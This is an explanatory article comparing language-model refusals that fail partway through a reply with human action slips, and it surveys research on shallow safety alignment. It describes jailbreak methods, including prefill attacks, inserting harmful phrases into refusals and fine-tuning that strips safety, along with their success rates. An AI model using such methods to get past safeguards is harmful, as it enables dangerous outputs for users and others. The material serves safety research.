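# Refusals that fail partway through a reply, compared with human action slips

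## What is a refusal that fails partway, and what is an action slip?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to decline harmful requests. A reply that declines is usually called a refusal. A refusal fails partway when the reply starts to comply and keeps complying, or when it starts by declining and then answers anyway. Psychologists study a human error that looks rather similar, called an action slip, in which the person's intention is right but their action departs from it.

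In 1890, the American philosopher and psychologist William James described very absent-minded people who go to their bedroom to change for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed, because those are the same first movements they make when going to bed every night. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman treats this as the classic capture error, a slip in which a more practised sequence of actions takes over from a similar intended one.

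The second case is a reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, to a request for bomb-making instructions in which the dangerous word was disguised. The model spelled out the word and wrote one sentence of an answer before continuing with "However, I cannot". Although James's diner completes the wrong routine and the model began to refuse after one sentence, in both cases the first steps seem to have prompted the next ones.

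### How a model writes a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the request and on everything already in the reply:

P(next token | request, reply so far)

The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the reply and runs the model again. This procedure, called autoregressive generation, has no step for deleting anything, so the model can correct a reply only by adding more text, which is why the correction above takes the form of a "However". The formula also has a single term for the reply so far, so it doesn't distinguish tokens the model chose from tokens somebody else put there.

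Diffusion language models instead fill in the whole reply over several passes, called denoising steps, so "partway through" can mean partway through the passes as well as partway through the text. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026), which examines safety in two such models, defines the early part of a reply in two ways, as the first 8 denoising steps and as the first 8 positions in the text.

### How training teaches refusal

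Developers usually teach refusal after a model has learned to predict text in general. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, set out the standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair each harmful request x with a written refusal r, and adjust the model to make that refusal more probable. Training pushes down this quantity, summed over the tokens of the refusal:

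loss = − Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Every token in the refusal counts toward the training loss, including the late ones, but the model predicts each one from the correct refusal up to that point. This basic form of training therefore gives the model practice at continuing a refusal but not at recovering from a bad start.

Preference training adds a comparison. For each request the data now hold a refusal r and a harmful answer h. One common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

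loss = − log σ( β [ log p(r|x)/p₀(r|x) − log p(h|x)/p₀(h|x) ] )

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how heavily a given shift counts. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer than it was under p₀. Reinforcement learning from human feedback serves the same purpose by rewarding replies that people prefer.

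*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) mentions requests about producing biological or chemical weapons as an example of what such training covers. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets a model to comply despite this training. Some companies also run separate programs alongside the model, which can stop a harmful exchange even when the model's own refusal fails. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

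### Words placed at the start of the reply

A prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues as its own. In Anthropic's API, a conversation normally ends with the user's message. If it ends with an assistant message instead, models that support prefills continue the reply from the end of that message.

Most uses of prefilling are mundane, but they show that a few characters at the start of a reply can set the style of the rest. An older guide from Anthropic gives the example of asking a model to extract a product's name, size, price and colour as JSON, a data format that other programs can read. Without a prefill, the model adds an introduction and an offer of further help. With a single opening brace as the prefill, it writes only the data. In another example, a model playing Sherlock Holmes drops out of character fifty turns into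 a conversation, and starting its reply with the character's name in square brackets returns it to the role.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. Agno, a software maker, dates the change to Claude 4.6 in its release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that a prefilled reply still produces an error. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* still offers the feature as a beta setting, and Huawei Cloud still supported it in August 2026, suggesting uses such as code completion and automatic email replies. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine can also set the opening words of a reply, whether or not the developer wants them to.

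An opening can also make refusal more likely, though it doesn't guarantee it. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a test in which every reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, began with a sentence declining the request. The model then handled 99% of one set of harmful requests safely. On one set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 10% to 29%, which is a large drawback, but the model still did not refuse most of them.

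### How researchers count failures

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a manipulated model gives a harmful answer. The rate depends on what counts as a harmful answer and how many tries the attacker gets.

The main test set in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) has 179 plainly harmful requests. Two judge models, which are language models used for grading, score each reply. One gives 0 to 5 points for how much the reply would help someone do harm, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the other gives a yes or a no. In the headline figures, an attack succeeds only if both scores reach 0.8. The attacker gets five versions of each kind of opening and needs only one to succeed.

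This gives two success rates. The first is for the most successful of the 23 kinds of opening, and the second is the share of requests on which any of the 23 worked, which allows up to 115 tries per request. For a fair baseline, Struppek and colleagues also put each request to the model 115 times with no prefill. The number of tries matters a great deal. Even without prefills, the 0528 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. With prefills, the best single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7. Counting a success with any of the 23 kinds brought the rate close to 100% for nearly every large model in the comparison.

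Replies that change course are hard to classify in any such count. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a method that takes little compute and labels a reply a refusal if it contains any of 18 stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "unethical", anywhere in the text. By that rule, the bomb reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku is a refusal, although it began with a sentence of answer. So is a reply that declines for a paragraph and then explains everything. *SafeSteer* also describes a judge model instructed to check whether the reply declines *instead of* giving a substantive answer. This should keep the second reply from counting as a refusal, but the judge must still label a mixed reply as either a refusal or not. The graded scores of Struppek and colleagues handle mixed replies better, but a reply that merely fails to refuse fully tends to score low, so it usually isn't counted in the success rate.

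### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists sort human errors by what the person intended. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason first asks whether the person meant to act. If not, the movement was involuntary, and Reason does not count it as an error. He then asks whether the actions went as planned. If not, the error is a slip (a failure in carrying out the action) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was probably wrong, and the error is a mistake.

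Reason illustrates the terms with examples from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose, and so prescribes the usual one, has made a mistake. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A lecture on kidney disease might help the junior doctor, but the physician with the misplaced decimal point already knew the right dose.

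Norman studied slips more closely, using roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection. Norman explains slips in terms of schemas, which are stored routines that run when they are active enough and their triggering conditions are met. An error can occur in forming the intention, activating the schemas, or triggering them.

| Where the slip arises | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
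|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person misreads the situation or specifies the action too loosely | Putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup |
| Activating schemas | An unwanted routine becomes active, or a needed one fades | Counting copied pages "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards |
| Triggering schemas | An active routine fires at the wrong moment, or not at all | A runner who is counting steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |

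Capture errors, including the one made by James's diner, belong in the middle row. Reason estimates that a closely related category, strong habit intrusions, makes up about 40% of all absent-minded slips. Norman declined to give percentages because he thought people were selective about which slips they wrote down.

The rows also overlap. One man picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman classifies this as misreading the situation but concedes that it could equally be a capture error. To classify such cases, Norman tried to record what each person had been thinking at the time. The nearest thing a language model has to an intention is harder to identify. An observer can point to what the training rewarded and to what the model does when nobody interferes with its reply.

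### Three ways a refusal can fail

Sometimes a refusal never starts, and the model answers a harmful request like any other. If the model has failed to detect the harm, the nearest human error is a mistake or a failure of recognition, and there is no right action under way to interrupt. The reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku began this way because the disguise hid the nature of the request, but it ended in a recovery, which is a return to refusal after a reply has begun to comply.

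A model that would normally refuse a request can also fail to do so when someone else writes the first words of its reply, called a prefill. Without prefills, Kimi-K2-Thinking usually refused harmful requests, and its refusal rate was one of the highest among the large models that Struppek and colleagues tested. With the most effective single kind of prefill, it gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests.

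A refusal can also start properly and fail later. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point in each refusal and had the model continue from there. The continuation could turn harmful even after a long stretch of declining.

A refusal that gives way, at the opening or later, somewhat resembles a slip, because the right response was available and another course took over. But in both experiments an outsider supplied the words that changed the course, whereas James's diner undresses without any prompting. A slip also requires an intention to depart from, and a tendency to refuse may or may not count as one.

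Knowing whether the two failures are really alike could help someone build a better refusal. More training on what counts as harmful will do little for a model that already refuses when nothing interferes, just as a lecture does little for a physician who misplaces a decimal point. The model would need a way to detect that its reply has gone wrong and stop. If the resemblance is only superficial, research on human slips may be of little use in building one.

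## How does a practised routine take over an intended action?

Whether a failed refusal resembles a slip depends partly on what causes slips. Norman's explanation starts with how little people have to think about when they do something they are good at. A driver going home does not plan each turn of the wheel, or even each turn in the road.

### Schemas, activation and triggers

Norman calls the theory an activation-trigger-schema system. A parent schema can set off child schemas. The highest-level parent schema is the intention, such as driving home. Its child schemas handle parts of the task, such as braking, avoiding obstacles and following the route, and they can have child schemas of their own.

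Every schema has an activation value, which measures how ready it is to run. When a person forms an intention, the parent schema becomes active and activates its children. Many schemas are active at once, because a drive takes many skills and lasts long enough for the driver to have other plans. Activation alone can't put actions in the right order. For example, the braking schema is active all the way home, but the driver should brake only now and then. So each schema also has trigger conditions, which describe the situation in which it should run.

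Norman assumes a trade-off between a schema's activation and how well the situation matches its conditions, so that a very active schema can run on a poor match, while a barely active one needs a good match. Norman gives no formula, but one could write the rule as

run the schema if f(activation, match) > threshold

where f rises with both. Many slips would be hard to explain if schemas needed an exact match. One person in Reason's collection sat down to work and reached up to take off a pair of glasses that weren't there. The missing glasses should have prevented that.

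Norman also assumes that people specify a skilled action only at the top level. Once the parent schema is active, the rest of the action runs largely on its own and needs attention only at critical choice points, where control can pass to a different continuation. This usually works well, since the driver can talk to a passenger or listen to the radio and still get home.

### The drive to the fish shop

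Norman's main example of a routine taking over is a drive from the university to a fish shop. The route is almost the same as the way home, which Norman has driven far more often. On this theory, the driver needs only to start the home-route schema and add one new schema for the deviation, with the turning as its trigger condition.

Most of the trip requires the same driving for either destination, so it goes well whether or not the deviation schema is still active. If that schema is active enough when Norman reaches the turning, the turning triggers it and he leaves the usual road. If its activation has faded, it may not be triggered even if the turning matches its conditions perfectly. The home-route schema is still active and the road ahead matches its conditions too, so Norman keeps driving and arrives home without the fish.

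The driver may still plan to buy the fish, and may think of it on leaving the university and again at the front door, but miss the turning because the schema was not active in between. Norman attributes this fading to ordinary decay and interference in short-term memory. It also explains the person who reported staring into a refrigerator and wondering why they were there. They had kept walking to the kitchen after forgetting what they wanted from it.

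Unlike the driver, who takes the home route on purpose and fails to leave it, the diner who ends up in bed never meant to start the bedtime routine. According to Norman, a strong enough habit needs only a partial match with the situation to activate its parent schema. Undressing in a bedroom in the evening is a fairly good match for going to bed. He writes, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." A capture error could therefore come from a habit that is too active, a deviation that is not active enough, or both, and an observer usually couldn't tell which.

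### What the diaries show

Norman's own 200 incidents are probably the most carefully recorded of the roughly 1,000 behind the theory. The person who slipped, or an observer, wrote each one down immediately and, if possible, noted how the slip was discovered. The others came from Reason's work, a book on pilot error, official accident reports and an older collection of pilots' errors, and some of these sources did not follow the same rule.

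Such reports are good evidence that capture errors happen and take recognisable forms, but they can't reliably show how often, because people record slips selectively and miss some. Norman thought that getting accurate rates would probably require filming long stretches of ordinary behaviour. Most slips also have several causes, and a short report is rarely enough to identify which ones mattered. Norman therefore recommended laboratory tests, and expected capture errors to be among the easier slips to reproduce.

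Reason's diary studies show more clearly when slips happen. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, report that 35 people in one of these studies recorded an average of just under one slip a day each. In strong habit intrusions, the category closest to capture errors, the routine that takes over is typically one the person has used often and recently. It also shares places, movements or objects with the intended action. One person leaving a library took out a wallet at the turnstile, as if to pay, despite knowing that no money was due.

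The goal or the surroundings usually also have to change, because otherwise the routine would have been the right thing to do. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route they normally drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, which sheared off the top deck and killed six people. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," the driver told the inquest.

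The remaining condition is that the person's attention is elsewhere. According to *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, people need to check from time to time that a routine is going as intended. If a worry or distraction takes up their attention at a choice point, they miss the check and a habit is likely to intrude. When Reason asked people how distracted they had been at the time of a slip, the median answer was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

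Reason also writes that during familiar tasks people's minds are almost always on something else, so without ratings from the many occasions when nothing went wrong, it is hard to say how much distraction adds to the risk. Too much attention can also cause errors. Someone who stops after an interruption to work out how far they have got may misjudge it and repeat or skip a step.

### Two levels of control

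In *Attention to Action* (1980), Norman and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice proposed a reason why attention should matter at choice points. They divided the control of action into two levels. At the lower level, which they called contention scheduling, schemas compete and the most active one runs. At the upper level, a supervisory attentional system can bias the competition. They argued that people need this system when an action is new, poorly learned, critical or dangerous, or when it requires planning. Otherwise, contention scheduling is enough.

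In Cooper and Shallice's version, the supervisory system influences action only by raising or lowering the activation of schemas, which then compete as before. Thinking of fish near the turning would boost the deviation schema. If the driver is deep in conversation and doesn't think of it, the schema gets no boost and the driver continues on the better-practised route.

The theory has trouble explaining why slips mostly happen during routine actions. If these actions can run without the supervisory system, its absence shouldn't disrupt them. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues, who studied people with brain injuries, raised this objection in 1991, and Cooper and Shallice list it among the theory's weaknesses. Schwartz's group suggested that the routine system has its own goals, and that slips occur when those goals lose control of the steps below them. The original theory explains the fish-shop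 driver's slip fairly well, because the driver is departing from a routine and so needs supervision. It has more trouble explaining why someone who makes tea every day pours water into an empty teapot one morning.

### A simulated cup of coffee

Norman and Shallice had set out their theory only in words, which made it hard to test properly. Cooper and Shallice turned it into a program that makes instant coffee from a simulated breakfast tray, and they included goals in the routine system, as Schwartz's group had suggested. The tray holds 13 objects, some of them irrelevant, such as a salt packet and a glass of juice. The program has 22 schemas, each with an activation between 0 and 1, and it selects a schema when its activation passes 0.6. On every cycle it updates each activation using

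net influence = weighted sum of (top-down, environmental, self and lateral influence) + noise

Top-down influence comes from a parent schema that the program has already selected. Environmental influence comes from the objects on the tray, so a spoon within reach activates the schema for picking things up. Self-influence usually keeps an active schema active, and lateral influence comes from rival schemas, which mostly suppress one another. The noise is a small random amount that breaks ties.

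With suitable weights, the program makes the coffee without error. In a typical run it takes 12 actions, starting with picking up the coffee packet and tearing it open. The order of some actions varies by chance, so the milk sometimes goes in before the sugar.

Cooper and Shallice produced slips by changing the weights. If the objects have too much influence compared with the parent schemas, the program starts toying with whatever is on the tray. If schemas sustain themselves too strongly, a larger routine can take over at the wrong time. In one run, the program picked up the sugar bowl and drank from it before making any coffee.

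The simulation shows that competition between schemas can produce both orderly behaviour and capture errors. It is weaker evidence that human slips arise this way. Cooper and Shallice assume that stress, tiredness and doing two things at once alter the weights in people, but in the program they altered the weights by hand, and different kinds of slip needed different alterations. The program also cannot reproduce the slip of adding sugar, adding milk and then adding sugar again, because it marks each subgoal as done until the larger task is over.

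### Slips without schemas

Cooper and Shallice wrote the schemas into their program. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, ask how a person would acquire them. A person would seem to need to know where adding sugar begins and ends to learn a schema for it, but may find that out only by learning the routine. Botvinick and Plaut also describe a waiter whose three regular customers take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls in their coffee. A single schema for making coffee can't cover all three, and three separate schemas would not reflect how much the routines have in common.

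Botvinick and Plaut's alternative is a recurrent neural network, in which the internal state at each step feeds into the next. The input describes the object in view and the object in hand, and the output is an action. They trained the network to predict the next step in correct sequences, much as developers train a language model. Four sequences were for making coffee and two were for making tea. None of the 50 units that hold the internal state stands for "add sugar" or "make tea", but the trained network still made each drink 100 times without an error.

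Botvinick and Plaut then imitated distraction by adding random noise to the network's internal state after every step. At low noise, the network usually carried out whole subtasks correctly and went wrong at the choice points between them. When it was making tea, its most common error was to add cream, which belonged only to the coffee sequences.

This error develops gradually. Adding sugar takes the same actions for tea and coffee, and only a slight difference in the network's internal state during those actions determines what happens afterwards. Noise can move the state for tea towards the state for coffee, often several steps before anything looks wrong. After adding the sugar, the network should put something down if it is making tea, or look for the cream if it is making coffee. If the state for tea has moved far enough, the network looks for the cream instead.

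How easily the network slips from one task into the other depends on how much it has practised each. Botvinick and Plaut retrained it on different mixtures of tea-making and coffee-making, and tested each version 500 times with the same amount of noise. When tea was five times as common as coffee in training, the odds of putting cream in the tea were 0.02. They rose to 0.07 with equal practice and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. Reason had reported the same tendency in people, who lapse from a less frequent task into a more frequent one.

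On this account, the fish-shop driver's whole internal record of the trip drifts until it looks more like a trip home than a trip to the fish shop, without any single schema having to fade. The drift may be complete well before the turning.

The network also predicts that noise in the middle of a subtask does more damage than noise near the end, because its states for different contexts are most alike in the middle. The resulting error appears only at the next choice point. Earlier theories do not obviously make this prediction. Reason's emphasis on attention at the choice point, for example, might lead one to expect that a distraction just before that point does the most harm. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) tested the prediction on people who made coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions, and found more slips after interruptions in the middle of a subtask than after interruptions at the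 end. This is good evidence for the network, because the prediction is a little surprising and came before the experiment.

In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) used further simulations to argue that the network has theoretical and empirical problems, and that explicit schemas and goals help to cause what people do. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for basic faults in the theory.

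Goals seem to be the harder problem for the network. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* argues that people don't learn routines the way the network does, and that the network can't account for how people direct their actions towards goals. It proposes learning from rewards to fix both problems. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a thesis, describes two experiments in which people adapted a routine quite readily when circumstances changed. This is hard to explain if they had learned only which steps usually go together.

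The diaries can't settle the dispute, because Norman's theory and the network both predict slips at choice points and toward the more practised task. The interruption experiment supports the network, while people's flexibility supports something more like explicit goals. A combination of the two is possible.

### Habits under time pressure

Researchers have found it hard to produce habits in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, people practised pressing particular buttons for particular pictures, and when the rules changed, they adjusted with little trouble. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick and colleagues (2019) suspected that these people had formed habits but had time to replace the habitual response before pressing a button.

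In the first experiment, 22 people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, then practised for four days, with 1,000 trials a day. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. When people could take their time, they needed an average of 44 trials to master the new arrangement. The same people needed 40 with a set of symbols they had barely practised, so the four days of practice seemed to have formed no habit.

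The researchers then took away the extra time. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth, whether they were ready or not. The symbol appeared between 0 and 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people could only guess. With about 300 to 600 milliseconds, they tended to press the old key for the swapped symbols. With more time, they increasingly pressed the new one, though a few habitual errors remained even at 900 milliseconds or more.

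Practice made these errors much more common. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, people pressed the old key 25 percentage points more often with the practised symbols than with the barely practised ones. In the next 300 milliseconds, the gap fell to 7 points.

Hardwick and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. The habitual response becomes ready at time A. The intended response becomes ready at a later time B and replaces it. Someone who responds at time t makes a habitual error if

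A < t < B

Both times vary from trial to trial, so the model gives a probability of error for each t. For 17 of the 22 people, it described the practised condition better than a model without habits did.

In a second experiment, 14 other people practised for 20 days, with 20,000 trials in all. Under time pressure they made even more habitual errors than the four-day group, by about 10 points in the early window. The new, correct response was ready at about the same time in both groups, which suggests that the habit had not become harder to override. Judging by the model, longer practice had instead moved A earlier, leaving a wider gap before B. The 20-day group also needed 76 trials to learn the new arrangement when they could take their time. Hardwick and colleagues think this was probably because they kept responding at the speed that had worked in practice.

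It seems possible to move B as well. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) describes two experiments that also forced people to respond at a set time. Rewards made the intended response ready sooner.

A habit that is ready a fraction of a second early can explain a wrong key press, but it can't fully explain the slip of Norman's driver, who is in no hurry and can think about the turning for several minutes. Hardwick and colleagues suggest that stress or a second task could expose a hidden habit just as haste does, which would bring their result closer to Reason's distracted diarists, but they tested only haste. Their more general finding, that a habitual response can be ready in someone who knows the right response and would give it with a little more time, probably does apply to slips like the driver's.

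Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reached a compatible conclusion from a new analysis of data on action slips. They found that habitual responses become active whatever the person's goal, but that people can also use them to pursue a goal. For example, the habit of driving home takes the driver in the right direction for most of the way to the fish shop.

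## Why does safety training protect mainly the opening of a reply?

People tend to slip into what they have practised most, and language models get uneven practice at refusing. Safety training changes the first few words of a reply a lot and later words much less, which researchers call shallow safety alignment. As a result, a reply that doesn't refuse at the start often goes on to comply. Researchers largely agree on this pattern but explain it differently.

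### How widespread the problem is

Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI tested 50 downloadable models from six developers and found none that fully resisted prefills. In most model families, the share of requests on which at least one prefill worked was about the same at every size, and in one Qwen3 family it rose with size.

The content of the prefill mattered more. On average across six recent large models, an opening that only agreed to help worked on 19.6% of requests. One that also named the topic worked on 47.1%, and the most effective kind worked on 73.7%. So agreement alone is usually not enough to switch a model from refusing to complying.

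Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer, which gives them room to reconsider, so they might be expected to do better, and some did. When Struppek and colleagues put general-purpose prefills at the start of the reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave a harmful answer to only 25% of requests, counting every request for which at least one of the 23 kinds of prefill worked. It typically explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 75% by the same count, compared with nearly 100% for most of the other large models.

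This resistance was fairly fragile. A prefill tailored to the model raised the attack's success rate to 92% for GPT-OSS-120B, and when the model skipped its reasoning the rate was at least 99%. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored prefill worked on 55% of requests, compared with about 32% for the best general-purpose prefill. Several other reasoning models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these replies as successful attacks because the harmful material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

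The requests mostly called for general information, so the rates might differ for harder technical questions. Not every current model shares the weakness. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every prefill they tried, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash often complied.

### Comparing models before and after training

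Qi, Panda and colleagues first diagnosed shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They studied two small models of the time, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each comes in a base version, trained only to predict text, and a chat version, also trained to refuse.

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer already written out. They fed the same request and answer to both versions of a model and compared their predictions at every token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

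D = Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where p(v) is the probability that the chat version gives to token v, q(v) is the probability that the base version gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two versions agree exactly. If the chat version gave a probability of 0.9 to a word of refusal and the base version gave it 0.1, with all other words lumped together, D would be about 1.8.

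For both models, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once several words of a harmful answer were in place, the chat version predicted the next word much as the base version did. Some of the difference between the versions is unrelated to safety, since the chat version has also learned to hold a conversation. But the low values later in the reply are hard to explain unless training did little to change how the model continues a harmful answer.

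A second experiment helps explain how such a model can still look safe. Qi and colleagues started the base versions' replies with a few words of refusal. Depending on the phrase, this reduced the share of requests that got harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. In ordinary text, someone who starts by declining rarely goes on to help, and the base models had evidently learned this. They could therefore produce most of a refusal before any safety training, and the training only had to teach them the first words.

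Safety training seems to have taught models stock openings for refusals. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two phrases. Newer models also repeat certain openings, though they vary more. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its replies to 1,000 harmful requests with the same four words. For harmless requests, the most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies.

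Safety training that protects mainly the opening of a reply fails when the reply already begins with harmful text. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues thought the cause was a gap in the training. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning would find it unnatural to begin a harmful answer and then refuse, so the model never sees an example of this. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself. A model that has already learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

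### Why expected words teach little

Lyu and colleagues looked for a cause in the mathematics of training. They argue that even a long written refusal mainly teaches a model how to begin a reply.

Their argument starts from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to extend whatever course the reply has already taken. In their formal definition, a model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text and every small number ε, there is a position t_c such that

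P(next token | request, reply so far) > 1 − ε   for every position after t_c

Lyu and colleagues assume that, once a reply is far enough along, the base model gives each next token a probability close to 1, whether the reply is a refusal or a harmful answer.

The next step depends on how a model learns from a token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, supervised training pushes its score up with a strength of

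1 − p

Training pushes less on a token that the model already gives a high probability. If the first word of a refusal starts with a probability of 0.02, the push toward it is 0.98. The push falls to 0.5 when the probability reaches 0.5, and to 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.99, which is nearly a hundred times weaker than at the start.

Preference training also lowers the probability of the tokens in the harmful answer. The same factor applies to these tokens, so training only weakly lowers the probability of a harmful token when that probability is close to 1.

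To turn this into a theorem, Lyu and colleagues first show that at late positions

size of ∇p < C √(2ε)

Here ∇p is the gradient of the predicted probabilities, which describes how much they respond to small changes in the model's internal parameters, and C is a limit on how much the scores respond. If ε is small, late predictions barely move in the first step of training. The model therefore stays nearly as certain as before, which keeps the next step's effect small too. After K steps, provided each one is small enough,

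size of (p after training − p before training) ≤ δ   for every position after t_c

where δ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The early positions have no such limit, so they absorb most of the change, and the result is shallow alignment.

### How well the theorem fits real models

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, well below 1.

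With ε at 0.5, the theorem restricts almost nothing, because the factor √(2ε) is 1 and the sensitivity it should limit is already below 1 for any set of probabilities. With ε at 0.01, the factor would be 0.14, which is a real restriction. An average probability of 0.5 for the correct token also means an average push of 0.5 on it, so later tokens should still contribute perhaps half as much to training as a very surprising first token. The theorem also requires each step to be smaller when there are more steps, and this alone limits how far training can move the model.

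Lyu and colleagues respond that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because there are usually several ways to say the same thing. They present the measurement as evidence for a weaker version of the assumption. This is reasonable, but the argument is incomplete because the training signal depends on the exact word, not its meaning.

Suppose that partway through a refusal the model gives "help" a probability of 0.50, "assist" 0.45, and all the words that would lead into a harmful answer a combined 0.05. If the written refusal has "help", training raises that word's score with a strength of 0.5. It lowers the score of "assist" with a strength of 0.45, and the scores of the harmful words with a combined strength of only 0.05. The model therefore learns much more about how to word a refusal than about continuing to refuse. If real refusals look like this, the idea behind the theorem still holds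 even though the theorem itself doesn't apply. Testing this would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways to go on refusing, which is harder than looking up the probability of one token.

There is some direct evidence that models learn less from text they already predict well. In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful answers and recorded the loss and the size of the gradient at each position. Both were much larger for the first few tokens. The model predicted the beginning of a harmful answer poorly and the rest fairly well, so most of the change happened at the beginning. Six steps of this training raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, which suggests that protection concentrated in a few words is easy to remove.

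Zhang and colleagues made a similar measurement on whole replies. For four harmful requests, a fixed stock refusal gave a loss of 6.74 and a gradient of size 58.56, while safe replies written in natural language for each request gave a loss of 1.23 and a gradient of size 7.34. These results fit the principle, but they don't compare positions within a reply. Zhang and colleagues also note that they did not separate the effect of familiar language from the effects of length and relevance to the request.

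A more basic difficulty is that the theorem, when applied to supervised fine-tuning, concerns the later words of a refusal, whereas the failure comes after the opening words of a harmful answer. The gap in the data that Qi and colleagues described seems to be a simpler explanation for this failure. Lyu and colleagues' account adds more in preference training, where the model does see harmful answers and might have been expected to learn from all of their tokens.

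### Two other explanations

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) also attributes the problem to weak gradients at late positions, but explains the weakness differently. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that an early token affects every later prediction, so the parameters behind it receive a training signal from many positions. A late token contributes only to its own prediction, and its signal has to pass through a longer context, which dilutes it. On this view, a token's position affects its training signal regardless of how predictable the token is.

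The evidence comes from comparing a chat model with a base model over about the first 20 tokens of a reply. The measure is the number of base-favoured tokens at each position, meaning those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. After a harmful opening, this number fell from about 45 near the start to 35 later on. In harmless replies it also fell, from about 30 to 25. This suggests that the pattern isn't specific to refusal, which fits a general theory about position. However, the two models came from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, so safety training is not the only difference between them. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were also mainly punctuation and formatting, which makes it less clear how the count relates to harm.

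The claim about dilution is open to doubt too. Nearly all these models are transformers, in which every position passes through the same number of layers, so a late prediction does not obviously have a longer route back to the parameters.

Whichever theory is right, a result from Bach and colleagues shows that safety training left some trace after the opening of a reply. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote, they penalised each token that the base model favoured more, in proportion to the difference between the two models. With four harmful tokens supplied at the start, this cut the rate of harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%. The penalty could help only if the two models still differed after those tokens. Four tokens is still early in a reply, though, and the trace may be fainter further on.

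Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a theory in which neither position nor predictability is what counts. Let h(t) be the harm to be expected from the finished reply, given its first t tokens. Young considers training that reduces the expected harm of replies the model writes itself, and proves that the training signal at position t is

Cov( h(t), ∇ log P(token t | reply so far) )

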